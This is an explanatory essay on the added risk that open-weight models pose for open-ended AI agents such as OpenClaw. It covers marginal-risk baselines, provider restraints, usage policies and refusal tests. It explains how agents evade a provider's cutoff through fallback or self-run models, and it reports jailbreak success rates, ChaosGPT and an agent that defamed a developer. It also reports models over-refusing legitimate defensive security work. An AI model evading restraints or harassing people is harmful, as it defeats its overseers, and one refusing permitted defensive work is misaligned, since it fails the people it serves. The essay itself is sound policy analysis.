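# The marginal risk of open-weight models over closed APIs for open-ended AI agents

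## Open-ended agents and the ways they reach a model

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, with access to tools such as a web browser or an email account, so that it can work toward a goal over many steps. An open-ended agent's goal has no set endpoint, so it can run for as long as somebody pays for the computing. Some companies keep their models on their own computers and sell access to them, while others publish models for anyone to download. A company that sells access can refuse a goal, monitor or slow requests, close the account, or withdraw the model. Once a company publishes a model, anyone with suitable hardware can run it without those checks. The marginal risk of publishing is the danger this adds to a world in which many open-ended agents already run on unpublished models.

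### Models, providers and operators

A model's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that training produces. The weights and widely available software are enough to run the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Meta's Llama models are open-weight, as are many Chinese models, including DeepSeek's. A closed model's weights stay with its developer, so everyone else can use it only through a service from the developer or a partner. Anthropic's Claude and the GPT models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT are closed.

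The usual way to use such a service is through an API (application programming interface), which lets software send requests to a model that someone else runs. Many companies also sell API access to open-weight models, so "open weights versus APIs" is not a strict contrast. The provider is the company that runs the model and answers the requests, whether the model is closed or open-weight.

The operator is the person or group that sets up an agent and gives it its goal. The scaffold, which sits between the operator and the provider, is the software around the model that supplies tools, memory and the loop. A language model alone only takes in and produces text, and the scaffold turns some of its output into actions. A restraint is anything a provider can do to refuse, observe, slow or stop an agent.

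### One turn of the loop

OpenClaw, which is free and open-source, is the best-known scaffold of 2026. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published it in November 2025 under another name. It runs on the operator's computer or a rented server, and the operator usually talks to it through a messaging app such as WhatsApp or Telegram. According to *Agents Unleashed*, a news piece from the height of the excitement, Mac Minis sold out as hobbyists looked for a separate machine to run their agents on around the clock.

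Suppose an operator has told an OpenClaw agent to look after the bug reports of a small astronomy program. OpenClaw's *Agent loop*, a page of the project's documentation, breaks a turn into stages, which in this case would go roughly as follows:

1. A message arrives, either from the operator or from a timer. OpenClaw works out which conversation it belongs to and makes later turns in that conversation wait.
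2. OpenClaw assembles the prompt. This contains its own base instructions, descriptions of the agent's skills, the memory files and the conversation so far.
3. It sends the prompt to the model. The model returns text, which may include a tool call: a structured request that names a tool and the inputs for it, such as "open the list of bug reports".
4. OpenClaw checks the inputs against the tool's specification and runs the tool.
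5. The result goes back to the model along with everything before it, and the model returns another tool call or a final answer. This step can repeat many times, as the agent reads a report, edits a file, runs the tests and edits the file again.
6. OpenClaw saves the transcript, and the turn ends.

The model does not operate the computer directly. It keeps nothing from one request to the next, so the scaffold has to resend the background each time. Whoever runs the model therefore receives the instructions, the relevant memories and the output of the tools, which together give a fairly full account of the work. Most of what a provider can learn about an agent comes from these requests.

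Memory is also part of the scaffold. OpenClaw's *Memory overview* describes a folder of plain text files on the operator's disk. MEMORY.md holds lasting facts and decisions, USER.md holds the operator's preferences, and a dated file for each day holds running notes. The model has no memory beyond what is saved to disk. When a conversation grows too long for the model to process, OpenClaw runs a silent turn that prompts the agent to save anything important, then summarizes the conversation. A scheduled job later moves useful material from the daily notes into MEMORY.md.

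The default instructions in OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md* tell the model, "You wake up fresh each session. These files are your continuity." They also tell the agent to ask before it sends an email or posts in public, and to record lessons in its files, including AGENTS.md. After a month, an agent may therefore be working from instructions that it partly wrote. Both the operator and the agent can also edit SOUL.md, which contains rules for the agent's behavior.

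### What keeps the agent going

An OpenClaw agent persists because something starts a new turn after each one ends. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, first-time setup creates an ordinary scheduled job named "Proactive check", which by default starts a turn every 30 minutes for the agent to check whether anything needs doing. If the agent finds nothing to report, it ends the turn without sending a message. The operator can edit, disable or delete the job. Older versions called this check the heartbeat and read a checklist from HEARTBEAT.md.

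Operators can add their own schedules and pair them with what OpenClaw's *Standing orders* calls "permanent operating authority" over a defined program of work. In its example, the agent compiles and sends a report every Friday and checks with the operator only if something looks wrong.

The timer runs in OpenClaw's process on the operator's machine, outside the model, and OpenClaw's *How automations work* notes that schedules survive a restart. A provider can refuse a request but can't cancel the schedule that produced it, so the same agent may send another request with the same goal half an hour later.

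An agent that a provider cuts off may also return with a different model. Its memory and its connections to email or calendar stay on the operator's machine, so the operator can change models without starting over. FitzGerald (2026), in *OpenClaw Shows AI Agents Don't Need to Be Vertically Integrated*, points out that the switch takes a one-line command. FitzGerald, who has worked on competition policy, counts this in the project's favor because it keeps customers from getting stuck with one company. The same feature looks like a drawback for anyone trying to restrain agents, because a provider that drops an agent removes only one replaceable part of it.

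OpenClaw can also switch models automatically. The operator can list fallback models, and when a provider fails to serve a request because of a rate limit, an unpaid bill or a rejected login (including a revoked key), the software can move to the next model on the list. Refusals don't trigger the switch, apart from a narrow exception for some of OpenAI's refusals on cybersecurity grounds. OpenClaw's developers chose this rule, but anyone may change the code, and an operator can always switch models by hand. The operator of MJ Rathbun, an agent that became notorious in early 2026, rotated between several companies' models, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*.

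### Open-ended and bounded goals

An agent can have a bounded goal even if its scaffold can run forever. A bounded goal has a stated end point, budget or time limit, after which the agent stops, while an open-ended goal has no state that counts as finished. The distinction is usually clear, but applying it takes some care.

"Fix this bug" is a bounded task. A bug report describes a fault, and the agent is done once it has changed the code so that the program works correctly. The agent might fail or spend hours without making progress, so a careful operator would set a time limit. Still, it is clear what success would look like and when the agent should stop.

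"Keep fixing bugs in science software" is open-ended because there is always more software with more bugs, even though each fix is a job like the one above. The weekly report is also open-ended, though dull, because there is always another one due.

The goal "make as much money as possible" has no end point, because a larger sum is always better than the present one. A bug-fixing agent could in principle have nothing to fix on a given day, but a money-making agent always has a reason to take another step. The goal also doesn't specify what kind of step to take.

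Whether an agent with a numeric target is open-ended can depend on what happens when it reaches that target. *The Lobster in the Machine*, from the United Nations University's Campus Computing Centre, gives a second-hand account of Felix, an OpenClaw agent that Nat Eliason built to run a business. It reports that Felix had earned over $100,000 in revenue toward a target of $1 million. Felix's goal is bounded if it shuts down at $1 million, but open-ended if Eliason would then set a higher target. Felix would look the same in either case until it reached $1 million.

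Where the operator sets the limit also matters. "Stop on Friday" in a memory file is an instruction that the model may lose track of or misread. The project's documentation warns that memory "does not enforce policy" and directs operators to approval settings and scheduled tasks for hard controls. An expiry date in the scheduler or a spending cap on the account works regardless of what the model does, so operators can limit an agent whether its model is open or closed.

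An open-ended goal need not be harmful, and a harmful goal need not be open-ended. "Keep fixing bugs in science software" is open-ended and sounds beneficial, while "Break into this company's mail server and copy the director's messages" is a crime with a clear end point. A provider that screens for harmful requests has something to find in the break-in but very little in the bug-fixing, at least at first, because an open-ended agent may cause harm through a step that nobody had in mind when the operator wrote the goal. Open-endedness and harmful intent therefore call for different restraints, though people discussing autonomous agents often confuse the two.

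Open-ended agents existed before OpenClaw. Auto-GPT, an open-source program released in March 2023, ran OpenAI's closed models in a loop to pursue whatever goals its user typed in. Within weeks, an anonymous user had started a version named ChaosGPT, whose goals included destroying humanity. It searched the web for information about nuclear weapons and posted threats on Twitter, with no further consequences.

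### Four routes to a model

An operator with a scaffold and a goal can reach a model in four ways, which differ in who receives the requests.

The simplest way to reach a model is to use a closed one through its provider. The operator opens an account, gets a key (a long password that the scaffold attaches to each request) and pays for the text that goes in and out. This can become expensive for an agent that wakes every half hour and runs on a model like Claude. The developer decides who may use the model and how long it stays available. If a partner such as a cloud company serves the model, the partner can also make some of these decisions.

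An operator can also use an open-weight model through its developer's own service. DeepSeek, for instance, publishes weights and also sells API access. The scaffold connects as it would to a closed model, using an account and a key, and the company receives every request. The only difference is that if the company refuses service, the operator can look for the same model elsewhere.

Companies that had no part in training an open-weight model can download its weights and sell access to it. OpenClaw's *Local models* mentions hosted versions of three Chinese model families, MiniMax, Kimi and GLM, on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to hosts. It also notes that operators can keep their data in the United States by choosing a version that runs there. These requests go through the host and any go-between like OpenRouter, but not through the model's developer.

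The remaining route is a self-run model, which is an open-weight model on hardware that the operator owns or rents. No provider stands between the scaffold and the weights. The same OpenClaw page warns that self-run models lack the safety filters that hosted providers apply, although the downloaded weights keep any refusal behavior the developer trained into them.

Operators who run a model on a personal computer have to accept lower quality. The smallest model that OpenClaw sets up automatically needs 8 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have. But a model that answers short questions well may fail at a full agent turn, which involves a long prompt and tool calls, and OpenClaw includes a check that cuts off smaller models when they start repeating themselves. The largest open-weight models need servers that few individuals own, so an operator who wants to run one will often have to rent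 the hardware.

| Route | Who could see the requests | Who could stop the agent's use of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model through its provider | The provider | The provider; the developer can also withdraw the model altogether |
| Open-weight model through its developer's service | The developer | The developer, on its own service only |
| Open-weight model through another host | The host, and any go-between | The host or go-between, on its own service only |
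| Self-run model | The operator | The operator; on rented machines, also the company that owns them |

The table shows who could act, but they may not do so. A host, for example, may keep no records and read nothing. On the self-run route, a company that rents out machines could switch one off after a complaint, but wouldn't ordinarily read the text passing through a model on it. The table also leaves out everyone the agent deals with. An email company, a bank or a code-sharing site can notice an agent's behavior and block its account, whichever model the agent uses.

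An agent can also use more than one route. The OpenClaw documentation includes a ready-made configuration with Claude as the main model and a self-run model as the first fallback, mainly so that the agent keeps working when the hosted service fails. If Anthropic revoked the operator's key, an agent configured this way could send its next request to a model on the operator's own computer, with the same memory files and the same goal.

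## What marginal risk means and what it is measured against

Marginal risk is the expected harm if a developer releases a model, minus the expected harm if it doesn't. A dangerous open-weight model can have a low marginal risk if the people who would misuse it are already doing the same things with a closed model, or a high one if closed providers would have stopped them. Marginal risk therefore depends as much on what would happen without the release as on the model, and people who argue about open weights often make different assumptions about what would happen.

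### The framework of Kapoor and colleagues

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a framework that much later work builds on. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model, such as the language models that drive agents. The paper's 25 authors came from universities, nonprofits and companies, including some with a stake in openness, such as Meta and the model-hosting site Hugging Face.

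"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" lists five properties that set open models apart from closed ones. Access is broader, and conditions on who may download a model are hard to enforce. For example, Meta offered its first LLaMA models only to researchers in early 2023, and the weights soon leaked. Users can customize an open model more deeply, including by training away its refusals. They can also run it on their own machines. The developer can't take back copies that people already have, and can't monitor or moderate what people do with them.

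For an agent that runs for months, the loss of recall and monitoring probably matters most, because the developer can't discover the agent late and still stop it. Kapoor and colleagues don't treat the contrast with closed models as absolute. Some closed providers sell fine-tuning (further training on the customer's own examples), which can also weaken a model's refusals. And a company that hosts an open model knows which model it is running, so the model's developer could ask it to help with monitoring.

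The framework itself has six steps, which the authors adapted from computer security. Applied to an agent that writes scam emails, they would go roughly like this:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. Here a lone scammer sets an agent to send personalized emails to strangers for as long as the money lasts.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. Scammers already write such emails by hand or with closed models.
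3. Describe the defenses that exist without open models, such as spam filters, browser warnings and fraud laws.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk. Perhaps their emails get past filters that would have caught the old ones, or perhaps they let scammers continue after a closed provider has thrown them out.
5. Ask how easily defenders could respond. Email companies might train better filters, possibly with the same open models.
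6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. One assumption here is that writing the emails was ever the hard part of the scam.

Kapoor and colleagues used these steps to grade seven earlier studies, one for each kind of misuse that people had linked to open models. Six were incomplete. The study of biological weapons, for instance, didn't compare a model's help with what anyone could find on the internet, and it gave no evidence about how well closed models' safeguards resist attempts to get around them. The study of malware had the same gaps. Only the study of computer-generated child sexual abuse material covered every step. It measured how common such images were on the relevant forums (under 1% of the material) and traced most of them to Stable Diffusion, an open image model.

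Kapoor and colleagues say that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong. They claim that the six studies, taken alone, don't show that open models add risk, but the studies don't rule out added risk either.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" also examines two cases. It finds considerable marginal risk in fake sexual images of real people, because users could fine-tune open image models to depict a particular person and nobody could recall the models. It finds little marginal risk in the automated search for software flaws, where ChatGPT and the open model Llama 2 both spotted the same bug in a sample of code. The second finding is out of date because it assumed that defenders would keep the better tools and that the balance between attack and defense wouldn't shift much as models improved, and models have improved enormously since early 2024. But the paper's point that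 defenders also search for flaws still holds. A closed provider that watches for this kind of misuse therefore has to tell honest customers from criminals who may be sending the same requests.

The framework covers people who misuse a model on purpose. A footnote excludes scenarios in which AI takes over, and the authors concede that their method can't handle dangers nobody has thought of yet. (The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) wrote for the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, also omits loss of control.) This is a problem for open-ended agents because they can do harm that nobody planned, which leaves no malicious actor to identify in the framework's first step. The other steps still make sense if the threat is defined as "an agent with this goal runs for months with nobody checking it", but that extends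 the framework, and the seven studies don't show what the result would be.

### Dangerous knowledge and running agents

Much of the early debate over open models was about what they could produce, such as instructions, emails and images. Agents change the problem because they change when a provider can intervene.

Suppose someone tricks a closed model into explaining how to make a dangerous pathogen. The provider may notice an hour later and close the account, but the person has already saved the explanation. Safeguards against sharing dangerous knowledge have to work before the model answers, because a single failure may give someone all they need. A closed model that anyone can trick once therefore offers little more protection against this kind of misuse than an open one.

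An agent, by contrast, needs the model at every step. An OpenClaw agent, which by default checks for work every half hour, starts 48 turns a day, or 4,800 over 100 days, and each turn sends at least one request to whoever runs the model. A provider that fails to catch the first thousand requests can still refuse later ones. Refusing them doesn't undo the harm already done, but it stops the agent from doing more with that provider's model.

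Even weak monitoring can therefore matter if the agent runs for long enough. Suppose that a provider has some chance *p* each day of noticing a harmful agent and stopping it at the end of that day. An agent that its operator wants to run for 100 days will then last, on average,

(1 − (1 − *p*)^100) / *p* days.

With a 1% daily chance of detection, that comes to about 63 days, and with a 5% chance, about 20. The same monitoring would be almost useless against a job that takes an afternoon. These figures are illustrative and assume that each day brings a fresh chance of detection. If the provider's filters can't recognize what the agent is doing, they are no more likely to catch it over 90 days than in one.

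A provider cannot intervene when users run the model themselves. In principle, open release therefore gives up more control when a model acts as an agent than when it only supplies knowledge. Whether this is true in practice depends on how often closed providers intervene.

The distinction isn't always clear. An agent may leave behind things that no longer need a model, such as stolen files or an ordinary program that keeps sending spam. Knowledge can also require repeated access, since a novice in a laboratory may need help every time an experiment fails. Still, the distinction matters for safety tests, because a test made up of questions measures what a model can tell someone, but not how much harm an agent could do over three months or how soon a provider would have stopped it. Most of the biology tests that Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) ran on OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss model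 for *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* were of this kind.

### Counting agent-days

Marginal risk can be written as a subtraction:

marginal risk = E[harm | release] − E[harm | no release]

Here E stands for the expected value, which is the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, summed over all possible harms. *CENTRY* (2026), which proposes a way to estimate AI risk continuously, also defines risk as the expected magnitude of harm. It adds that a model's risk changes with the conditions in which people use the model.

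A convenient unit for agents is the agent-day, meaning one agent running for one day. Suppose 1,000 operators each want to run a risky agent for 100 days, and every agent-day on a closed model carries the same small expected harm. Closed providers refuse 200 operators at the start, stop another 200 at day 10, and never stop the remaining 600. A developer then releases an open model, and all 400 operators whom the closed providers refused or stopped move to it.

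| Operators | Agent-days with closed models only | Agent-days after the open release |
|---|---|---|
| 200 refused at the start | 0 | 20,000 |
| 200 stopped at day 10 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| 600 never stopped | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Total | 62,000 | 100,000 |

Openness adds 38,000 agent-days. If the open model is less capable and an agent using it does half as much harm per day, the addition is equivalent to 19,000 agent-days on a closed model. If the closed providers had stopped nobody, all 1,000 operators would have finished their runs anyway and the release would add nothing, even though the open model would be just as dangerous and just as impossible to recall.

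*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) gives a good reason to report the result as an amount of harm rather than a percentage: a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths. The release in the example increases agent-days by 61%, but the percentage would be the same if there were only 10 operators and the increase were 380 agent-days.

The example leaves out several things that could change the result a lot.

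Some of the 400 might give up instead of moving. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) point out in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that switching from a closed model to an open one may be relatively costly, because of the computing the open model needs or the work of connecting it to other systems. OpenClaw makes the connection easy but doesn't provide the hardware. If only half of the 400 moved, and the open model did half the harm per day, the addition would fall to 9,500.

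Which agents the providers stop could matter even more, because stopping a minority can prevent most of the harm if those agents are harmful enough. The example treats every agent as equally harmful, but a competent provider would stop the worst ones first. If the 400 stopped agents were ten times as harmful per day as the rest, the closed-only total would be equivalent to 80,000 ordinary agent-days, and the open release would add 380,000.

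Marginal risk can be negative under this definition, because the release could also change what the other 600 operators do. If they all switched to the weaker open model to save money, their harm would fall by the equivalent of 30,000 agent-days. The excluded operators add only 19,000, so total harm would go down. This seems unlikely, since people would have to give up a better tool they already have, and a cheap model would presumably attract new operators as well.

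Finally, harm may not be proportional to agent-days. Williams and colleagues expect accidents to increase roughly with the number of people exposed, which is consistent with simply counting agent-days. They are more worried about loss of control. Two models that each carry a 1% chance of disaster could double the probability, and several escaped models might make one another more dangerous. If they are right, the last 38,000 agent-days could be more dangerous than the first.

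### Four baselines

The example used closed models, policed as they actually are, as its baseline (the situation without the release). Other baselines give very different answers. The table below compares different baselines with the same world after the release, which has 100,000 agent-days at equal harm per day. The table assumes that the ideal provider stops every risky agent after that agent's first day.

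| Baseline | Agent-days without the release | Added by the release |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0 | 100,000 |
| Closed models, ideally policed | 1,000 | 99,000 |
| Closed models, as actually policed | 62,000 | 38,000 |
| An equally capable open model already available | 100,000 | 0 |

Studies of whether models help attackers often use a baseline without AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), for example, uses historical rates, case studies and expert judgment to estimate the risk without language models, then estimates how much the models add. This works for cyberattacks, which predate language models, but less well for loss of control, which the paper treats as having no such baseline. A baseline without AI is also the wrong comparison for measuring the effect of openness, because it attributes to the open release 62,000 agent-days that closed models were already supplying.

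Many open-ended agents already run on closed models, so those models can serve as a baseline. They are hard to describe accurately, because providers may not apply every safeguard they could. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed release is safer, and want analysts to examine how well its safeguards work. In their framework for open models, Tse and colleagues similarly acknowledge that providers of closed models can in principle monitor use, limit requests and revoke accounts, but that the contrast is "less clean in practice".

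The ideal provider still belongs in the table because it shows how much an open release could add if closed providers improved. A government deciding whether to require stricter monitoring from closed providers would want to know that open models might undo much of the benefit. But 99,000 is a poor estimate of what an open release adds today. If the providers now let 600 of the 1,000 agents run to the end, those 600 can't be attributed to the release.

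The best baseline for measuring what openness itself adds is closed models as providers actually police them. Measured this way, the marginal risk of an open release rises when closed providers become stricter and falls when they become careless, even though the open model has not changed. If closed providers stopped nobody, openness would look harmless, but only because all of the harm would already be happening through closed models.

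A developer deciding whether to publish a model has reason to include existing open models in the baseline. If an equally capable open model is already available, the 400 excluded operators have already switched to it, and a second adds no marginal risk. If the existing model does half as much harm per day, the baseline is equivalent to 81,000 agent-days and the new model adds 19,000. OpenAI made this kind of comparison for gpt-oss, against both open models and its own closed model, o3.

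Companies haven't settled on one baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a review of developers' safety policies, separates a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. It finds that developers don't consistently specify which one they use. Williams and colleagues counted thirteen organizations with published safety frameworks as of October 2025, at least six of which referred in some way to risk relative to competitors' models. The strongest version of such a provision lets a company weaken its own safeguards after a rival releases a similar model with weaker ones.

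*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* raises a further problem with counting rivals' models, particularly those not yet released. Each company might behave recklessly because it expects the others to, and each could then correctly describe its own contribution to the risk as small.

### Small increases that add up

The arithmetic behind the zero in the last row of the table is correct, but the zero shouldn't reassure anyone very much. Suppose two companies publish equally capable open models on the same day. Each model adds nothing if the other is counted as already available, but together they add 38,000 agent-days.

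Williams and colleagues discuss a similar legal puzzle. A worker spends a career in five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two of them would have been enough to cause cancer. Each mine's owner can truthfully say that the worker would have developed cancer anyway. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every owner liable.

The same thing can happen gradually. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), to which over 100 experts contributed, warns that small increases from successive releases can compound into a large increase in total risk, even if each release looks acceptable by itself. In the invented example, the open model that does half as much harm per day as a closed one adds the equivalent of 19,000 agent-days. If its developer then publishes ten upgrades that each close a tenth of the gap with the closed model, each upgrade adds the equivalent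 of 1,900 agent-days over the one before. A rule that allowed any release adding less than 2,000 would allow all ten, and the harm from open models would double to 38,000.

Open models are especially prone to this because the increases are hard to reverse. A closed provider that discovers a problem can fix the model for all its customers at once, as Bengio and colleagues note, but the developer of an open model can't make anyone install an update. An open model's contribution to the baseline therefore mostly stays, at least until defenses improve, whereas a closed model's can shrink. The next developer can then treat the open model's contribution as part of the existing baseline.

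*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls judging each open release against the previous one a "slippery slope" and warns that using existing models as the baseline could let total risk grow exponentially. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, uses the milder term "risk creep". Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* argues that a developer's own release assessment uses a standard that keeps changing, without outside oversight. It notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba followed within weeks with open models of similar ability, without comparable evaluations.

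Developers who rely on marginal risk know about the problem. Wallace and colleagues judged the marginal risk of gpt-oss to be small, but they say developers should also consider absolute risk when releasing open models, because a series of releases could otherwise raise capabilities to dangerous levels "even without any clear step change". Absolute risk is the total, with nothing subtracted. In the example, it is 100,000 agent-days whether the latest release added 38,000 of them or none.

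If total risk counts too, a developer can't approve a model just by showing that it is slightly worse than something already on the internet. A fixed baseline also helps prevent this, because a comparison with the world of 2023 doesn't reset after every release. But knowing the total doesn't tell a developer what to do about it. If other people's models already account for all of the harm, holding back one more won't remove any. The Frontier Model Forum also worries that fixed standards would handicap careful companies while others go ahead with weaker safeguards. It makes sense to ask both what a release would change and whether the total is tolerable. If the total is too high and no single release is responsible, the remedy probably has to come from governments or from developers acting together.

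Absolute risk is also harder to measure. Williams and colleagues observe that catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, so it is usually easier to compare two models' risks than to quantify either one. Agents are also hard to count. A closed provider can at least search its own accounts for agents that have been running for months, but nobody has a comparable set of accounts to search for self-run models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes how hard it is for researchers to track where open models spread and what people do with them.

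## Refusing a goal

In the invented example of 1,000 operators, closed providers turned away 200 before their agents had done anything. Refusing at the start prevents more harm than stopping an agent later, but only if the provider can recognize a dangerous goal. This is fairly easy when the goal is to harass somebody, but much harder when the goal is to make a business grow forever, which harms nobody as stated. An open release therefore gives up a lot of protection against agents with plainly harmful goals, but very little against agents whose goals sound harmless.

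### Training, filters and policies

When people say a company's AI refused a request, they may mean that the model declined it, a filter blocked it, or the company's rules forbid it. The distinction rarely matters on a closed service, but it matters a great deal once a developer publishes the weights.

A model's trained reluctance to fulfill certain requests is part of its weights, so everyone who downloads the model gets it. An OpenClaw agent running on a self-hosted model may still decline to write a threatening letter, even though no company can see the request.

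A filter is separate software, often a smaller model, that runs on the provider's computers, checks requests and answers, and blocks some of them. A developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, but Casper and colleagues point out that anyone running the model can trivially switch it off. The news site Forkast describes this happening with Kimi K3, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026. Moonshot's hosted service had a safeguard layer, but it does not cover copies running on other people's machines.

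A usage policy is a list of rules that customers accept when they open an account. The policy doesn't block anything by itself, so providers enforce it with filters and staff. Customers also have a reason to follow it, because they could lose their accounts. Someone who has downloaded the weights can run the model without an account, so that reason doesn't apply to them.

A company's filters don't exactly match its policies. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* tells customers that running into a block "does not by itself indicate a violation", and Anthropic lets some customers, such as security researchers, apply for looser filters. A closed provider can therefore refuse a stranger's request but help a hospital's security team with the same one. An open-weight model has the same trained tendency to refuse for everyone who downloads it, at least until they change it.

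The reluctance may also have little to do with safety, since an agent can be very reluctant to discuss politics but still willing to break into a server. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government, found that Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, censored its answers heavily in Chinese but relatively little in English, Spanish or Arabic.

### What the policies require of agents

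Anthropic's current policy took effect on November 12, 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. It bans a long list of uses, including hacking, fraud, spam and harassment, and sets extra conditions for "high-risk" uses. If an agent gives someone personal legal, medical or financial advice, or recommends whether to hire them or lend them money, a qualified person must review the result before anyone relies on it. The person affected must also know that AI was involved. Anthropic waives the review for some decisions that wholly favor the person, such as paying an insurance claim.

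The policy's closest thing to a rule about unattended operation covers machines that could hurt people. If an agent controls a drone or an industrial press without human approval of each action, a qualified person must be able to watch it and stop it at any time. The machine must also stop or hold a safe state if it loses its connection to Anthropic's service. These requirements don't apply to an agent that runs an online shop, and Anthropic exempts business operations from the high-risk conditions as long as they don't involve advice or decisions about a specific individual.

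Anthropic makes users responsible for whatever their agents do through browsers and other tools. Its *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* gives examples of prohibited uses, including surveillance, phishing, click farming and harassment campaigns across several platforms. These examples all concern harmful conduct. Anthropic doesn't limit an agent's running time or require its goal to have an end point.

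OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in effect since November 20, similarly ban automating high-stakes actions without human review in sensitive areas such as employment, credit, medicine and critical infrastructure. These actions include transactions and submissions that materially affect someone's rights, safety or access to services. The policies also ban harassment, defamation, scams and spam.

OpenAI has a few further rules for ChatGPT agent, its own ready-made agent. In *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* (2025), OpenAI tells users not to automate stock trading or other investment transactions. This rules out one way of pursuing the goal "make as much money as possible", but it also rules out a single bounded trade. The rule applies to ChatGPT agent, so it wouldn't cover an OpenClaw agent that uses a GPT model through the API.

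Google's rules are the oldest and shortest of the three. Its *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) requires human supervision of automated decisions that materially harm people's rights in areas such as employment, finance and housing. It also bans harassment, spam and fraud. Google uses automated systems and human review to look for violations, according to its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* help page.

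| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval | A qualified person reviews high-risk advice and decisions | A person reviews high-stakes actions in sensitive areas | A person supervises decisions that harm someone's rights in high-risk areas |
| Unattended operation | No general limit; someone must be able to stop dangerous equipment | No general limit | No general limit |
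| Harassment | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Spam and fraud | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Goals with no end point | No rule | No rule | No rule |

None of the three companies bans operators from giving Claude, GPT or Gemini an open-ended goal, even one that keeps an agent working indefinitely. Their rules cover what the agent does while pursuing the goal, and in some areas they require a person to check those actions.

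Providers have good reasons not to ban open-ended goals. A ban would block an agent that compiles a report every Friday, and operators could comply by adding an end point so distant that it made no difference, such as a revenue target of a trillion dollars. Most open-ended agents are probably harmless, so a provider that refused them all would lose many customers and prevent little harm.

Closed providers could still be stricter. OpenAI used to review developers' applications before they launched. According to the changelog in OpenAI's policy, in October 2022 it stopped making compliant developers wait for approval, and two weeks later it stopped requiring them to register their applications. It switched to monitoring for violations instead. A provider could bring back some form of advance review for agents that run for months, and ask the operator for a spending cap or an expiry date. The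 developer of an open-weight model could do the same, but only for people who use its own service.

### What licenses add

A license is the closest thing to a usage policy that comes with downloaded weights. Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model under the MIT license, according to Goniomma's *GLM-5.2 passes the frontier vibe check* (2026). The MIT license, which was written for ordinary software, lets anyone use, change and sell the work as long as they keep the copyright notice. It doesn't forbid any uses, require human approval or limit autonomy.

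Some developers attach conditions to the use of their models. Meta's Llama licenses, for example, have come with an acceptable use policy that prohibits harassment and other harmful conduct. But Meta can't see what people do with their copies, so to enforce the policy it would have to hear about a violation from someone else, identify the operator and sue. The threat of a lawsuit might deter a company with a reputation and a legal department, but it seems unlikely to deter an anonymous person who is already willing to break the law against harassment.

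The written rules are weaker for open models, but neither a closed provider's policy nor the MIT license forbids an open-ended goal.

### How often models refuse

The most informative public comparison of what agents refuse in practice is CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), because it covers both plain requests and long agent tasks. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers with no added filter, as a self-hosting operator would, and ran the American models with the filters that ordinary customers get.

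In one test, CAISI sent 30 single requests for help with cyberattacks, each with an openly malicious or unauthorized purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them. It still refused most when CAISI added whichever of 30 public jailbreaks (ways of getting around a model's safeguards) worked best against it.

In another test, GLM-5.2 worked as an agent on ten tasks from ExploitBench. Each task supplies a version of Chrome's JavaScript engine with a known flaw, and the agent has up to 300 turns to build the most powerful attack it can to exploit it. GLM-5.2 never refused. This work is more useful to an attacker than answers to most single questions, but the tasks aren't overtly malicious, since security researchers build such attacks too. CAISI concluded that the model's safeguards don't fully prevent help with cyberattacks when the request isn't overtly malicious.

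Refusals are harder to rely on when the model is running an open-ended agent. A person who wants something terrible often has to say so, but an agent several hundred steps into a job may ask the model only to fix an error in a file. The model then has to infer from the surrounding text whether the job is harmful.

SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, found a larger gap between open and closed models. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive hacking or in biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark on it. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most malicious requests, and the results likely differ because the requests were worded differently. GLM-5.2 seems to refuse requests that sound criminal and to accept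 technical work that could be either criminal or legitimate.

Claude's refusals had a drawback. A model that refuses nearly every hacking task also refuses to help people defend their own systems. A commercial model refused to help Hugging Face during an attack, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026).

The next GLM model drew a harsher assessment. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported that simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests, while the same techniques never worked against Claude with its safeguards on. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has a commercial interest in this conclusion. Still, the result fits what CAISI and SaferAI found for the previous model.

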